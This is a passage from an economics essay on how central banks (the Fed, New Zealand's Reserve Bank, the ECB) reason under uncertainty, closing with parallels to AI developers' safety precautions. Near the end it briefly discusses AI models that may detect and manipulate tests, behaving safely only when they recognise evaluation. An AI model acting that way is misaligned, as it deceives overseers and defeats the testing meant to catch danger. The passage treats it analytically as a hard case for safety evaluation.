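During the Fed's seven years near zero after 2008, inflation mostly stayed below its 2% target. Such shortfalls can gradually make slumps harder to fight. If people come to expect lower inflation, normal interest rates fall too, leaving the central bank less room to cut. Suppose the economy is at the lower bound a third of the time, with inflation of 1%, and the bank achieves 2% the rest of the time. Average inflation is then only 1.67%. To bring the average up to 2%, the bank has to aim for 2.5% when the economy is away from the bound.

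In August 2020 the Fed adopted a strategy along these lines. After inflation had been persistently below 2%, it would aim for inflation moderately above 2% for some time, but it didn't say how far above or for how long. It also said it would respond to shortfalls of employment from its maximum level, so low unemployment by itself would no longer be a reason to raise rates. In September it promised to keep its rate near zero until the labour market had reached maximum employment and inflation had risen to 2% and was on track to exceed it moderately. Strategies that make up for past misses depend on promises about the distant future. The Cato Institute has collected warnings about such promises from Fed officials, one of whom spoke of "intrinsic limits on our ability to make credible promises" more than several years ahead.

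The Fed did not raise its rate until March 2022, when consumer prices were rising by about 8% a year. In 2023 Gauti Eggertsson and Donald Kohn, who had since left the Fed, argued that the framework and the September promise had helped delay the response. Both policies guarded against inflation that was too low but offered little protection against inflation that was too high. Defenders of the framework reply that it allowed only a moderate overshoot, and that supply shortages and government spending caused most of the inflation.

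Making up for past misses of the inflation target could justify perhaps half a percentage point of extra inflation, far less than what occurred. The requirement to reach maximum employment first probably did more harm, since it gave the Fed a reason to wait while inflation rose. But the Bank of England had no such framework and began raising rates only three months before the Fed. Given the effects of rate changes reported earlier, a delay of a few months can explain only a small part of the surge. The Fed removed both changes from its strategy in its 2025 review.

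### New Zealand's "least regrets"

New Zealand's central bank called this kind of reasoning "least regrets" and used it to explain policy decisions in both directions. *A least regrets approach to uncertainty*, published in September 2021, describes how the bank's Monetary Policy Committee applied the idea. The committee starts with its main forecast and identifies the most likely ways the economy could depart from it. It then asks how much it would regret its policy in each case, given its targets of inflation between 1% and 3% and the highest sustainable level of employment. Hawkesby, Dunstan and Parata, who wrote the paper, stressed that the approach was not meant to be "rigid or formulaic".

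In March 2020, as the pandemic arrived, the committee cut its rate from 1% to 0.25% and pledged to keep it there for at least twelve months. It stopped at 0.25% partly because commercial banks' computer systems couldn't handle zero or negative rates. It also bought government bonds to lower longer-term rates, and late in 2020 it began offering banks cheap loans. The bank temporarily lifted limits on risky mortgages.

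In the scenarios the bank published in May 2020, unemployment reached between 8% and 12%, and inflation stayed below 1% for an extended period. Inflation had already been below the 2% midpoint of the target range for about a decade. The committee feared that workers who lost their jobs would struggle to find work again, and that expected inflation would fall when the bank had little room left to cut interest rates. It therefore decided to deliver stimulus "sooner rather than later" to reduce the risk of doing too little.

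The slump was far shorter than the bank had feared. Output fell by 10% in one quarter of 2020 and rose by 14% in the next. The bank had expected house prices to fall by 9% that year, but they rose by 17%. Still, in February 2021 the committee said it would not change policy until it was confident of sustainably meeting its inflation and employment goals. In May it signalled that rates would have to rise, and in July it stopped buying bonds. It considered a rise in August, but the country went into lockdown the night before the decision, and the committee held its rate. It announced that its path of least regrets was now to reduce stimulus further. The first rise, of a quarter point, came in October.

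Adrian Orr, then governor, later complained that people treated "least regrets" as a single policy when the phrase had covered three.

| From | What the committee most wanted to avoid | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Too little stimulus | Cut to 0.25%, pledged to hold for a year and bought bonds | A deep but very short slump |
| February 2021 | Tightening too soon | Waited until it was confident of meeting both goals | Inflation of 5.9% by the end of the year |
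| August 2021 | Doing too little, too late | Raised its rate from October, reaching 3.5% a year later | Inflation of 7.3% by mid-2022, back below 3% by September 2024 |

In July 2022 Orr acknowledged, in a statement from the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, that the committee's decisions had influenced the 7.3% figure.

The bond purchases also cost money. The bank bought more than NZ$50 billion of bonds when their yields were very low, and bonds lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1% a year loses about a quarter of its market value if yields rise to 4%. The bank lost roughly NZ$10 billion, which the government had agreed to cover. Part of this was a transfer, since the purchases also let the government borrow more cheaply. The bank could measure the loss fairly easily, but it couldn't tell how much the purchases had helped the economy.

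### The bank's verdict on itself

The law requires the Reserve Bank of New Zealand to review its monetary policy at least every five years. In its first such review, *In retrospect* (November 2022), the bank concluded that the easing of 2020 was largely warranted but that it should have tightened earlier in 2021. It said that the committee had known in 2020 that it might come to regret its policy, but had judged that bringing high inflation down later would be less regrettable than dealing with deflation and depression.

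At the launch of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Review and Assessment of the Formulation and Implementation of Monetary Policy (RAFIMP)* (2022), the bank's chief economist, Paul Conway, said that if the committee had tightened earlier in 2021, inflation would probably have been a little over 6% instead of a little over 7%. To keep inflation within the target range, he said, the committee would have had to raise its rate to almost 7% in the middle of the pandemic, which he called implausible.

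The second figure is consistent with the British estimates described earlier. A rate nearly seven points higher would have lowered inflation by about four points, or 0.6 points for each point on the rate. It is more useful to compare the committee with one that had started raising rates some months earlier, because hardly anyone thought it should have kept inflation within the range whatever the consequences. The bank itself estimated that the delay added about one point to inflation.

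The bank asked two outside experts to comment. Lawrence Schembri, a former deputy governor of the Bank of Canada, called policy nimble and largely consistent with its objectives. Warwick McKibbin of the Australian National University thought the bank had responded better than many of its peers but called its bond purchases excessive, a harsher judgement than the bank's own.

Michael Reddell, a former economist at the bank, told RNZ (*Reserve Bank review finds worst-case economic scenarios were avoided*, 2022) that the bank had "pulled their punches". He said everyone could see that the bank should have tightened earlier, but that the review didn't explain which of the bank's systems, people or models had led it to wait. Brad Olsen, an economist at the consultancy Infometrics, said that a bank willing to cut rates so hard against the risk of a slump should have been willing to raise them just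 as hard. Infometrics had called for a half-point rise in August 2021. Nicola Willis, then the opposition's finance spokeswoman, told the NZ Herald that the bank was marking its own homework.

The review listed nine areas for improvement, most of them concerning data, models and policy tools. One was caution in making promises about future interest rates in uncertain times, but none dealt with how the committee compares one regret with another. In *Our response to the 2022 monetary policy review*, Chen and Richardson (2025) report progress on these areas, including weekly estimates of economic growth and models that separate the effects of supply and demand on inflation. They also report evidence that a tight labour market contributed more to inflation in New Zealand than in other rich countries, which weakens the defence that the inflation came from abroad.

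According to Dann (2025), in *Covid response*, Conway now says that earlier or more aggressive tightening might have lowered inflation sooner. But he says it would have been difficult with the data available and could have conflicted with the committee's mandate to support employment. Such a conflict is hard to reconcile with the 2022 review, which said that the inflation and employment goals had not conflicted, and with the bank's belief by August 2021 that employment had already reached its sustainable level.

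### What the committee could have known

As finance minister, Willis commissioned an independent review, which she released in September 2026. Xinhua's *New Zealand review says COVID stimulus lasts too long* (2026) identifies the reviewers as Athanasios Orphanides, a former governor of Cyprus's central bank, and David Archer, a former assistant governor of New Zealand's. Orphanides had studied how faulty estimates of the output gap may have misled the Fed in the 1970s, so he knew the danger of judging old decisions by revised data.

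The two reviewers praised the speed of the first response. According to interest.co.nz's *The stimulus was too strong for too long* (2026), they concluded that policy then took "a full year" to adjust to the fact that the stimulus had already worked. Farrar (2026), in *What the Reserve Bank got wrong and right with the Covid-19 response*, reports that they also found that the bank had prepared too little for interest rates near zero, and that its employment mandate, which the government had added before the pandemic, steered it away from price stability. The opposition objected that the government planned to publish the review just weeks before an election. But the review's main finding matches the bank's own view that it should have tightened earlier, although the reviewers and the bank disagree about how much the bank could have known.

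The March 2020 cuts still seem justified. Nobody knew when a vaccine would arrive, and commercial banks expected a wave of defaults. The committee could not have foreseen Russia's invasion of Ukraine or how long supply shortages would last. Orr accepts that lifting the mortgage limits proved unnecessary but describes it as a precaution, which seems fair.

The February 2021 decision is harder to defend because output and house prices had already rebounded. In a speech a year later, published by the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, Orr said that by early 2021 the bank was "in a much more certain position" about how the economy was responding. This gave it the confidence to bring back the mortgage limits, yet the committee was still waiting for more confidence before changing interest rates. The committee had reasons for caution, since business lending was falling, wage subsidies had ended and few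 people were vaccinated. Even so, it could have seen without a better forecast that it required confidence to reduce stimulus but not to continue it.

Later inflation is a poor guide to the size of this mistake, because countries where policymakers never spoke of "least regrets" had similar inflation. The table uses figures from Orr's speech.

| | Inflation, end of 2021 | Unemployment, end of 2021 | Policy rate, February 2022 |
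|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 5.9% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| United States | 7.0% | 3.9% | 0–0.25% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Euro area | 5.0% | 7.0% | −0.5% |
| Australia | 3.5% | 4.2% | 0.1% |

New Zealand had the highest policy rate of the five, so the phrase didn't make its committee unusually slow to act. Its inflation later peaked lower than in Britain, the United States or the euro area, though Europe suffered more from the rise in gas prices after the invasion of Ukraine. New Zealand's economy also needed higher rates sooner than most. It had the lowest unemployment in the table, and by late 2022 its domestically generated inflation was at a record 6.6%.

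### Which regret was missing?

"Least regrets" was closer to Greenspan's approach than to Savage's minimax regret. Like Greenspan, the bank started with a forecast and used judgement to adjust for the errors that would do the most harm. It published scenarios but didn't work out the regret from each option in each of them. It also concentrated on the most likely departures from its forecast, which meant using rough probabilities, and Savage's method doesn't use probabilities.

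A strict calculation might have helped in February 2021, but only if the committee had included the right states. The regrets below are invented.

| Choice | Slump returns | Recovery as forecast | Economy overheats | Largest regret without the overheating column | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all the stimulus | 0 | 1 | 9 | **1** | 9 |
| Withdraw it gradually | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | **3** |
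| Withdraw it fast | 8 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

If the committee considers only a slump and a normal recovery, it keeps all the stimulus. If it also considers overheating, it begins a gradual withdrawal. But if it thinks overheating would be easy to correct, with a regret of 2 instead of 9, keeping all the stimulus is best again.

The second mistake is closer to what happened. The committee had considered high inflation and judged that it could bring inflation down later, but it seems to have underestimated how much output and how many jobs would be lost in doing so. The 1997 and 2001 minutes show that the FOMC also assumed it could easily reverse its policy, and in those years inflation stayed low enough for the assumption to hold.

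The committee had also made its policy harder to reverse. The bank kept its cheap loans to commercial banks available until December 2022 because it had promised to and thought that breaking the promise would damage its credibility. By then it had been raising interest rates for more than a year. It later said that it could have included a clause allowing it to end the programme early, with reasonable notice, if the economy recovered faster than expected, although this might have made the programme less effective. If the committee had considered the drawbacks of being unable to stop, it might have thought the clause worth including in 2020.

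## Responses to persistent inflation and uncertainty, 2021–2026

For two decades, central banks that wanted to insure against bad outcomes had set interest rates lower than their forecasts implied. In 2022 some central bankers used the same reasoning to argue for higher rates. In *Monetary Policy and the Great Volatility*, delivered at the Jackson Hole conference that August, Schnabel, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, described two ways of dealing with inflation, which had reached about 9% in the euro area. A central bank could move cautiously, on the view that monetary policy is poorly suited to supply shocks, or respond forcefully, even at the risk of lower growth and higher unemployment. Schnabel recommended the forceful course and called it the "robust control" approach, borrowing the name of the formal method.

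### The case for force

Schnabel began with doubt about how long inflation would last, admitting that for a year and a half most central bankers had underestimated its persistence. She repeated the advice that the economist Carl Walsh had given at the same conference about 20 years earlier, which was to assume, when in doubt, that inflation is persistent. She also wanted central banks to pay more attention to the latest prices at every stage of production, and to say little about future interest rates beyond their general direction.

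The bank's credibility worried her too. Over the previous year, euro-area consumers' average forecast of medium-term inflation had risen from 3% to almost 5%, and professional forecasters' long-run average had reached a record 2.2%. People who understood finance well and thought they had a say in wages or prices had recently raised their forecasts more than others. Less informed people mostly go by experience, so their forecasts would probably fall when inflation did. She doubted that the better informed would lower theirs as easily.

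She argued, finally, that acting late would do more economic harm. If high inflation became entrenched, which she said had not yet happened, removing it could take a deeper slump than in the early 1980s. Firms that rely on intangible assets, such as software and research, tend to borrow less, so interest rates affect them less. These assets made up 23% of euro-area investment, up from about 12% in 1995. Many studies also found that the Phillips curve had become flatter, so a given loss of output lowers inflation by less.

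This last argument is the weakest of the three. If interest rates have little effect on inflation, forceful action does a lot of economic harm whenever the bank takes it. Acting early is better only if entrenched inflation takes much more tightening to remove than new inflation does. Schnabel's case also didn't need worst-case reasoning, because a Bayesian committee that agreed with her that the likelihood and the cost of entrenched inflation were both "uncomfortably high" would have raised rates forcefully too.

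### The case for patience

People who favoured patience pointed out that raising interest rates doesn't increase the supply of gas. Energy makes up about 9% of the spending in the euro area's price index. If energy prices rise by 40% and stay there, they directly add about 3.6 percentage points to inflation for a year and nothing after that. A rate rise that takes more than a year to work would lower prices only after the jump had dropped out of the inflation figures. Households that pay more for imported energy also have less to spend on other things, which already weakens demand. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, argued along these lines in the European Parliament in November 2021. The ECB had also made the mistake of tightening too soon in 2011, when it raised rates twice while inflation was above target and reversed both rises before the end of the year as the debt crisis deepened.

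The ECB still accepts this argument for small shocks. According to a speech it published in October 2025, looking through temporary shocks avoids unnecessary swings in output and employment, and policy works too slowly to offset a shock that fades quickly. But the argument holds only if the jump in energy prices does not spread to wages and other prices. That was a reasonable hope in 2021, but by August 2022 inflation excluding energy and food was above 4%, so the price rises had clearly spread.

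### What the ECB did and what followed

The ECB raised its deposit rate from −0.5% in July 2022 to 4% in September 2023, the fastest tightening in its history. It held the rate there for nine months, then cut it in steps to 2% by June 2025.

Euro-area inflation peaked at 10.6% in October 2022 and fell below 3% within a year. It was 2.1% in October 2025, according to Eurostat's *Annual inflation up to 4.0% in the euro area* (2026). The euro-area economy grew by less than 1% in both 2023 and 2024, and Germany's shrank, but unemployment stayed near its lowest level since the euro began. In *Macroeconomic, fiscal and financial stability in a shock-prone world*, slides for a September 2026 talk, Schnabel (2026) credits "decisive monetary policy" with bringing inflation back to target without a recession.

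The evidence on inflation expectations is mixed. *Back to basics in an uncertain environment* (Lagarde, 2026) cites an ECB assessment that expectations had become anchored closer to 2%. But in March 2026, *Navigating inflation and employment in an era of supply shocks and AI* (Schnabel, 2026) reported that median expectations in household surveys remained elevated, and that the average had been creeping up even before energy prices jumped again.

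The ECB raised rates fast but did not follow a robust rule. It started when inflation was almost 9%, months after the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve, and its rate stayed below current inflation until the autumn of 2023. With inflation at 8.9% and no output gap, Taylor's rule would have set the rate above 14%. Hardly anyone recommended that, because forecasters expected much of the inflation to fade. The ECB was therefore relying partly on the argument for patience even while it raised rates.

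### Would inflation have fallen anyway?

Either tighter policy or fading shocks could have brought inflation down. The timing suggests that fading shocks caused much of the early decline. When inflation peaked in October 2022, the ECB had been raising rates for only three months and the deposit rate was still 0.75%. Energy prices then fell. Core inflation, which excludes energy and food, peaked later, so monetary policy had more time to affect it.

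As a rough check on size, the British estimates cited at the beginning imply that a rise of 4.5 points would lower prices by between 1.4% and 4.5%. Inflation fell by more than 8 points. Even the highest estimate explains only about half of that fall, and only if the whole effect arrived in a single year.

Those who favour forceful action can reply that such estimates come mostly from years when the public trusted the inflation target, and that tightening in 2022 may have helped mainly by preserving that trust. This is plausible, but it can't be confirmed because nobody knows how much inflation people would have expected if the ECB had waited.

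Japan is an imperfect comparison. Its central bank kept its policy rate below zero until March 2024, yet inflation peaked at only 4.3% and fell to about 2% by early 2024, though it later climbed again. But after decades of very low inflation, the Japanese public was less likely to expect prices to keep rising.

Schnabel's slides measure the effect of tightening with the sacrifice ratio, which divides the output lost by the fall in inflation. In the work they cite, by Kristin Forbes, Jongrim Ha and Ayhan Kose, the ratio was unusually low after the pandemic. But the calculation attributes the entire fall in inflation to monetary policy. Suppose a country loses 2% of a year's output while inflation falls by 8 percentage points, which gives a ratio of 0.25. If inflation would have fallen by 5 points without tightening, then tightening lowered it by only 3 points, and the ratio should be 0.67.

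A low ratio doesn't refute Schnabel's warning about acting late either, because she was describing what would happen if inflation became entrenched. Lagarde acknowledged the general problem in June 2026. She said that a bank that acts early to stop expectations from drifting cannot reliably judge how far to raise rates or tell afterwards whether the rise was necessary.

### What more insurance would have cost

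Brandao-Marques and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund estimated what the ECB would have done under a more robust policy. They started from the Fund's January 2023 forecast and worked out which shocks would produce it in a model estimated on euro-area data from 1980 to 2016. Then they made the model economy more prone to inflation, found the simple policy rule that performed best there, and applied that rule in the original model with the same shocks.

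| | Original model | Inflation-prone model |
|---|---|---|
| How closely wages follow past inflation (0 to 1) | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| How closely prices follow past inflation (0 to 1) | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Average time a price stays fixed | 5 quarters | 4 quarters |
| Rule's response to inflation | 1.68 | 1.94 |
| Rule's weight on last quarter's rate | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The left-hand column shows the rule they estimated from the ECB's past behaviour, and the right-hand column shows the robust rule. Each number describing the inflation-prone economy lies at the edge of the 90% range consistent with the data. This keeps the bad case plausible, although they don't show that it is the worst one. Their method is closer to Levin and Williams's tests in rival models than to Hansen and Sargent's game with an opponent.

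The robust rule raises the peak rate from 3.7% to 4.3% and brings inflation down to 2% before the end of 2024, instead of leaving it slightly above 2% in 2025. The ECB actually stopped at 4%, about halfway between the two peaks.

To estimate the harm from misjudging inflation persistence, Brandao-Marques and colleagues use a simpler model in which persistence is either moderate or high. If the central bank prepares for high persistence and persistence turns out to be moderate, its loss is 9% larger than under the best policy. The opposite mistake makes the loss 60% larger. If the two percentages applied to losses of the same size, a Bayesian bank would prepare for high persistence whenever it put the probability of high persistence above 13%. Since high persistence means larger losses under any policy, the true threshold is probably lower.

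Brandao-Marques and colleagues used revisions to ECB survey respondents' inflation forecasts to gauge how persistent each respondent thought inflation was. A forecaster who thinks inflation is persistent will revise the two-year forecast along with the one-year forecast. By that measure, the forecasters' views at the end of 2022 ranged from no persistence to a great deal.

The case for this insurance is good, but it assumes that the central bank is credible, because the robust rule changes rates gradually and part of its effect comes from people expecting high rates to last. The economists also warned against cutting rates too soon. The ECB began cutting in June 2024, when domestic inflation was still elevated, as Schnabel said in her March 2026 speech. Inflation still settled near 2%, which suggests that the extra insurance was unnecessary, but not that taking it out would have been a mistake.

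### What the Federal Reserve's staff preferred

In their background paper for the Federal Reserve's 2025 review, Garga and colleagues judge policies by expected loss. They mention robust control only in a footnote, where they warn that the policies it leads to can be sensitive to assumptions about the worst case.

Their objection is fair, as the wide range of robust rules for the same small US model showed. But expected loss is just as sensitive to probabilities, and Fed staff don't attach any to the alternative scenarios they prepare for the FOMC, so each member has to supply their own. Garga and colleagues also point out that scenarios can leave out extreme events, and that discussing such events too often can make them seem more likely than they are.

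They suggest using simple rules that work well in many settings, while noting that none works well in all of them. They compare these with "optimal control", a calculation of the best path for interest rates in a particular model. Fed staff usually do this calculation as if one scenario were certain. Garga and colleagues simulate a policymaker who is unsure, and who at first thinks a recession is likely and sets a low rate. The recession doesn't come, but by the time the policymaker gradually realises this, the low rate has stimulated the economy too much. The policymaker then has to raise the rate above the path that would have been best without the fear of recession. Setting a low rate to insure against a slump can therefore lead to higher rates later, as New Zealand's committee found.

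### Two revised strategies

In its new strategy of August 2025, the Federal Reserve removed the two changes it had made in 2020 and stopped treating the lower bound on interest rates as the central problem. It said the strategy should work across a broad range of economic conditions.

The ECB had announced a similar change in June. According to the Bundesbank's *Key results of the 2024/2025 monetary policy strategy review* (2025), the ECB's 2021 strategy stressed forceful or persistent action particularly when inflation was below target, because of the lower bound on interest rates. The new strategy promises such action against "large, sustained deviations" in either direction. Khaleej Times (2025) reported that officials had fought over the promise to act forcefully. The ECB (2025) said the new statement was also more explicit about using scenarios to assess risks around the main forecast.

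Critics wanted a fuller explanation of what had gone wrong. ING's *ECB gives itself a pat on the back* (2025) found no meaningful self-reflection in the review and noted that many ECB officials were still describing the inflation surge as transitory in 2021.

Both banks had designed their earlier strategies to prevent a repeat of the low inflation of the 2010s, and the new versions are more balanced. But the ECB's wording leaves open how to judge whether a deviation will be sustained. That depends on how persistent inflation is, which the ECB misjudged in 2021.

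### Publishing scenarios

Central banks have increasingly used scenarios to show that their central forecast may be wrong. Ben Bernanke, the former Fed chair, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in April 2024, after the Bank badly underestimated inflation. He advised it to give its central forecast less prominence and to publish alternative scenarios.

In November 2024 the Bank of England set out three explanations for persistent inflation. Inflation might fade as the global shocks passed, it might fade only after a period of weak demand, or it might not fade fully because wage- and price-setting had changed permanently. The central forecast used the second case, but committee members disagreed about which was most likely. In May 2025 the Bank published one scenario with weaker demand and another with more persistent inflation. Five members voted that month for a quarter-point cut,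 two for a half-point cut and two for no change. Scenarios helped to explain such disagreements, but couldn't show how much weight the committee as a whole gave each scenario.

The Bank of Canada went further in April 2025, when nobody knew which tariffs the United States would impose. It replaced its usual forecast with two scenarios. In one, negotiations removed most of the tariffs and inflation stayed close to 2%. In the other, a lasting trade war caused a recession in Canada and pushed inflation above 3% for a time. The bank resumed publishing a main forecast in October. In dropping the forecast, the bank was honest about what it didn't know, but it also made its performance harder to check. Without a forecast, outsiders can't count one-sided errors, and two scenarios without probabilities are hard to prove wrong.

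A scenario also needs an assumption about interest rates. Garga and colleagues report that Sweden's central bank uses a model in which the policy rate follows a simple rule, while the ECB and the Reserve Bank of Australia assume that the rate doesn't change. A scenario with a fixed rate shows how much trouble a shock could cause, but not how the bank would respond. If the bank publishes a rate path, however, people may mistake it for a promise. Once a bank publishes scenarios regularly, even leaving one out can look like a signal.

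In December 2025, *How the ECB can stay in a 'good place'*, a briefing for the European Parliament, suggested that the ECB add scenario analyses to its policy statements. The ECB had good reason to want them, because recent predictions had been wrong. Lagarde recalled that most models had predicted US tariffs would weaken the euro against the dollar, and that many observers had expected the European Union to retaliate. Instead, the euro rose sharply and the EU did not retaliate. Markets had also priced in ECB rates as low as 1.5%, but the bank stopped cutting at 2%.

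### The energy shock of 2026

War in the Middle East pushed oil to nearly $120 a barrel in March 2026. The ECB prepared an adverse and a severe scenario that month, and in June it raised its rate by a quarter of a point. Some observers called this an "insurance hike". Lagarde rejected the label because the ECB's main forecast already justified the rise. That forecast showed inflation staying above 2% in 2027 and 2028 if the rate did not change. Staff had added a milder scenario for the June meeting, in which energy prices fell faster. Lagarde said the rise was justified in every scenario and called it "by design, a robust decision".

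This use of "robust" differs from the one in robust control. If one action is best in every scenario, a bank doesn't need to choose between Bayesian policy and minimax. But a bank can move rates in a direction that is right in every scenario and still get the size of the change wrong. In the invented table below, the best rise depends on the scenario, and regret is the square of the difference, in quarter points, between the chosen rise and the best one.

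| Rise | Regret if mild (best rise 0.25) | Regret in main forecast (best rise 0.50) | Regret if severe (best rise 1.25) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.25 | **0** | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.50 | 1 | **0** | 9 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 4 | **4** |

Of these options, only the rise of 0.25 is better than holding in all three scenarios. Minimax regret selects 0.75, which is worse than holding in the mild scenario. A bank that requires a move to be better than holding in every scenario will therefore tend to choose the amount that suits the mildest one. This requirement does less harm if the bank can move again soon, as the ECB could, but it is a poor test for a decision that the bank can't easily follow up.

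An interim peace agreement brought oil down to about $73 by the end of June, but annual energy inflation then climbed from 8.5% in June to 21.0% in October. After its June rate rise, the ECB announced another quarter-point rise in its *Monetary policy statement* (2026) of 10 September and raised its inflation forecasts to 2.5% for 2027 and 2.1% for 2028. Euronews' *ECB holds rates at 2.5%* (2026) reports that the bank left the rate unchanged in October, on the day Lagarde said she would leave office early.

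Inflation reached 4.0% that month, almost half of it from energy. It eased to an estimated 3.7% in November, according to Xinhua's *Eurozone inflation falls to 3.7 pct in November* (2026). Core inflation was 2.4%, the same as in February, before the war. The ECB's interest rate is well below current inflation but equal to the 2.5% inflation it forecasts for 2027, so its policy is much gentler than the one Schnabel recommended in 2022. The stability of core inflation supports that choice so far.

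If energy costs keep squeezing profits, a given rise in wages could add more to inflation next year than it would have before the war. In the euro-area data that Brandao-Marques and colleagues examined, wage rises led to higher prices when profits were low but had very little effect when profits were high. Bert Colijn, an economist at ING, told clients in a note that businesses were still mostly absorbing higher energy costs in their profits and might be delaying price rises.

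### Doubt about AI and productivity

The spread of AI gives central banks a new source of uncertainty. In her March 2026 speech, Schnabel asked whether AI would raise productivity enough to make up for an ageing workforce and lower immigration. If it does, the economy can produce more without pushing up inflation, and a central bank that underestimates this will keep rates too high. But higher productivity would also make investment more profitable and so raise the natural rate of interest, the real rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. An unchanged policy rate would then stimulate the economy more than before.

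In Taylor's rule, higher potential output lowers the recommended interest rate, while a higher natural rate raises it. If AI raises potential output by 1% more than staff realise, the true output gap is a percentage point lower and the rule's rate should be half a point lower. If AI also raises the natural rate from 2% to 2.5%, this adds the half point back. A central bank that is confident of faster productivity growth therefore can't conclude from this alone that it should cut rates.

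Schnabel thought AI was more likely to raise inflation than lower it in the short run, because data centres use a lot of energy and the industry competes for scarce chips and skilled workers. Any extra output may come later.

Some people draw the opposite lesson from the 1990s, when Greenspan correctly judged that technology was raising potential output before the headline statistics showed it. Schnabel gave two reasons for more caution now. Productivity data had already shown signs of improvement when Greenspan made his judgment, whereas euro-area productivity growth was still subdued. Households' inflation expectations were also more fragile after the recent surge in inflation, so a mistake would do more damage. She concluded that central banks should rely on data rather than a "speculative narrative".

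Waiting for data is reasonable when nobody knows whether AI warrants a higher or a lower interest rate. But early productivity gains may be hard to see in the aggregate figures, as Schnabel warned, so a central bank that waits for proof could misjudge the economy's capacity for years. It can partly protect itself by responding less to its estimate of the output gap, which AI makes less reliable, and more to inflation.

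## What carries over to AI developers

A central bank that misjudges inflation can usually correct its interest rate within a couple of months. It has decades of data, and most of its critics share its goals of stable prices and steady output. When a company decides whether to release a new AI model, evidence about its last one may not apply, some mistakes could be permanent, and people disagree about how to weigh a useful product against a small chance of disaster. The model may also behave differently in tests than in use. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, have published reasons for their safety decisions but don't compare them with monetary policy, so the parallels are inferences, some stronger than others.

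### What survives the differences

The amount of data determines how much doubt is reasonable. With 100 observations, the recommended error rates raised the bank's step in the one-period example only from 1 to between 1.07 and 1.13. With four observations, the same error rates allow much larger errors, and the step rises to between 1.34 and 1.64. A central bank can treat this doubt as a small correction, but for a developer it can change the decision. Waiting doesn't necessarily bring more data. Anthropic (2026) says that laboratory studies of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

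Risk management, as Greenspan practised it, relied on being able to change course. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add restrictions later or withdraw the model. But it can't recall the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, after publishing them or having them stolen. It also can't undo an attack the model has helped someone carry out. The case for acting on a best guess and correcting it later is therefore much stronger for a limited release than for published weights. In the earlier disinflation example, being able to stop early raised the acceptable chance of failure from 2% to 20%. Monitoring and gradual release could be very useful to a developer for the same reason.

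Economists can differ by a factor of a hundred on how much weight to give output, but they agree on what they are weighing. Developers have no common scale for lost revenue, blocked research questions and deaths in a biological attack. Sims's check is still useful, because a company can ask how likely a disaster would have to be to justify a precaution. Suppose a safeguard causes a loss of 1 whether or not the model is dangerous, and prevents a loss of 200 if it is. The safeguard is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 0.5%. For someone who puts the prevented loss at 2,000, the threshold is 0.05%. People with these two estimates can still agree on the safeguard if they both put the chance of danger above 0.5%.

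Models that recognise tests are the hardest case for these methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks, warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". If a safe model and a dangerous one behave identically whenever they recognise a test, the chance of confusing them is 50% whether developers run ten such tests or ten thousand. Robust control considers only models that the data can't easily rule out, but these test results can't rule out either model. Records of real use can help, though some harms could happen before the records revealed the danger.

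### Precaution without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards that it was not sure the model needed. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required a higher level if a model reached a danger threshold or if the company could not show that the model was well below it. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3 because Opus 4 did clearly better on key tests than the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

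This is close to minimax, since Anthropic prepared for the more dangerous of two possibilities without giving either a probability. But it ruled out the need for protections beyond ASL-3 and designed that level mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers. Robust control similarly limits the worst cases a policymaker prepares for.

Anthropic accepted some extra computing costs. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check questions and answers and block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though they occasionally block legitimate questions too. To protect the model's weights, the company used more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access and early limits on how fast data can leave its systems. In February 2026 it called the costs of ASL-3 reasonable. A Bayesian company could have made the same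 choice, because a low-cost safeguard against a very large loss is worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold for them. By February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was ambiguous too. The company's new policy keeps the ASL-3 safeguards or something at least as strong. Later models may well need them, but a precaution becomes permanent by default if removing it requires evidence that no available test can provide. New Zealand's rate-setting committee had a similar problem in early 2021, when it required confidence to reduce stimulus but not to continue it. A developer should therefore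 decide in advance what evidence would end a precaution, and check that its tests could produce that evidence.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks such as booking travel. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this, but treated it as High and activated the matching safeguards. It later took the same precaution with the reasoning version of GPT-5.

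In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised the first decision but said it was an open question whether the framework could prevent misuse while still supporting beneficial uses. The precaution's downsides include any legitimate research that the safeguards block. OpenAI's definition implies that the company could lift the precaution by showing that the model doesn't meaningfully help novices. That would probably take the kind of trial that Anthropic ran, which had ambiguous results.

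Outsiders can also mistake a precaution for a finding. Fortune (2025) wrote that the classification meant ChatGPT Agent could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats, a stronger claim than OpenAI made. A central bank that publishes its worst case also risks being misread in this way.

By September 2026, some of the doubt was about the safeguards rather than the models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI calls a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI strengthened its protections because it found that Astra meets this threshold. More evidence about what Astra can do is unlikely to remove the need for those protections,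 so the company has to find out whether they work.

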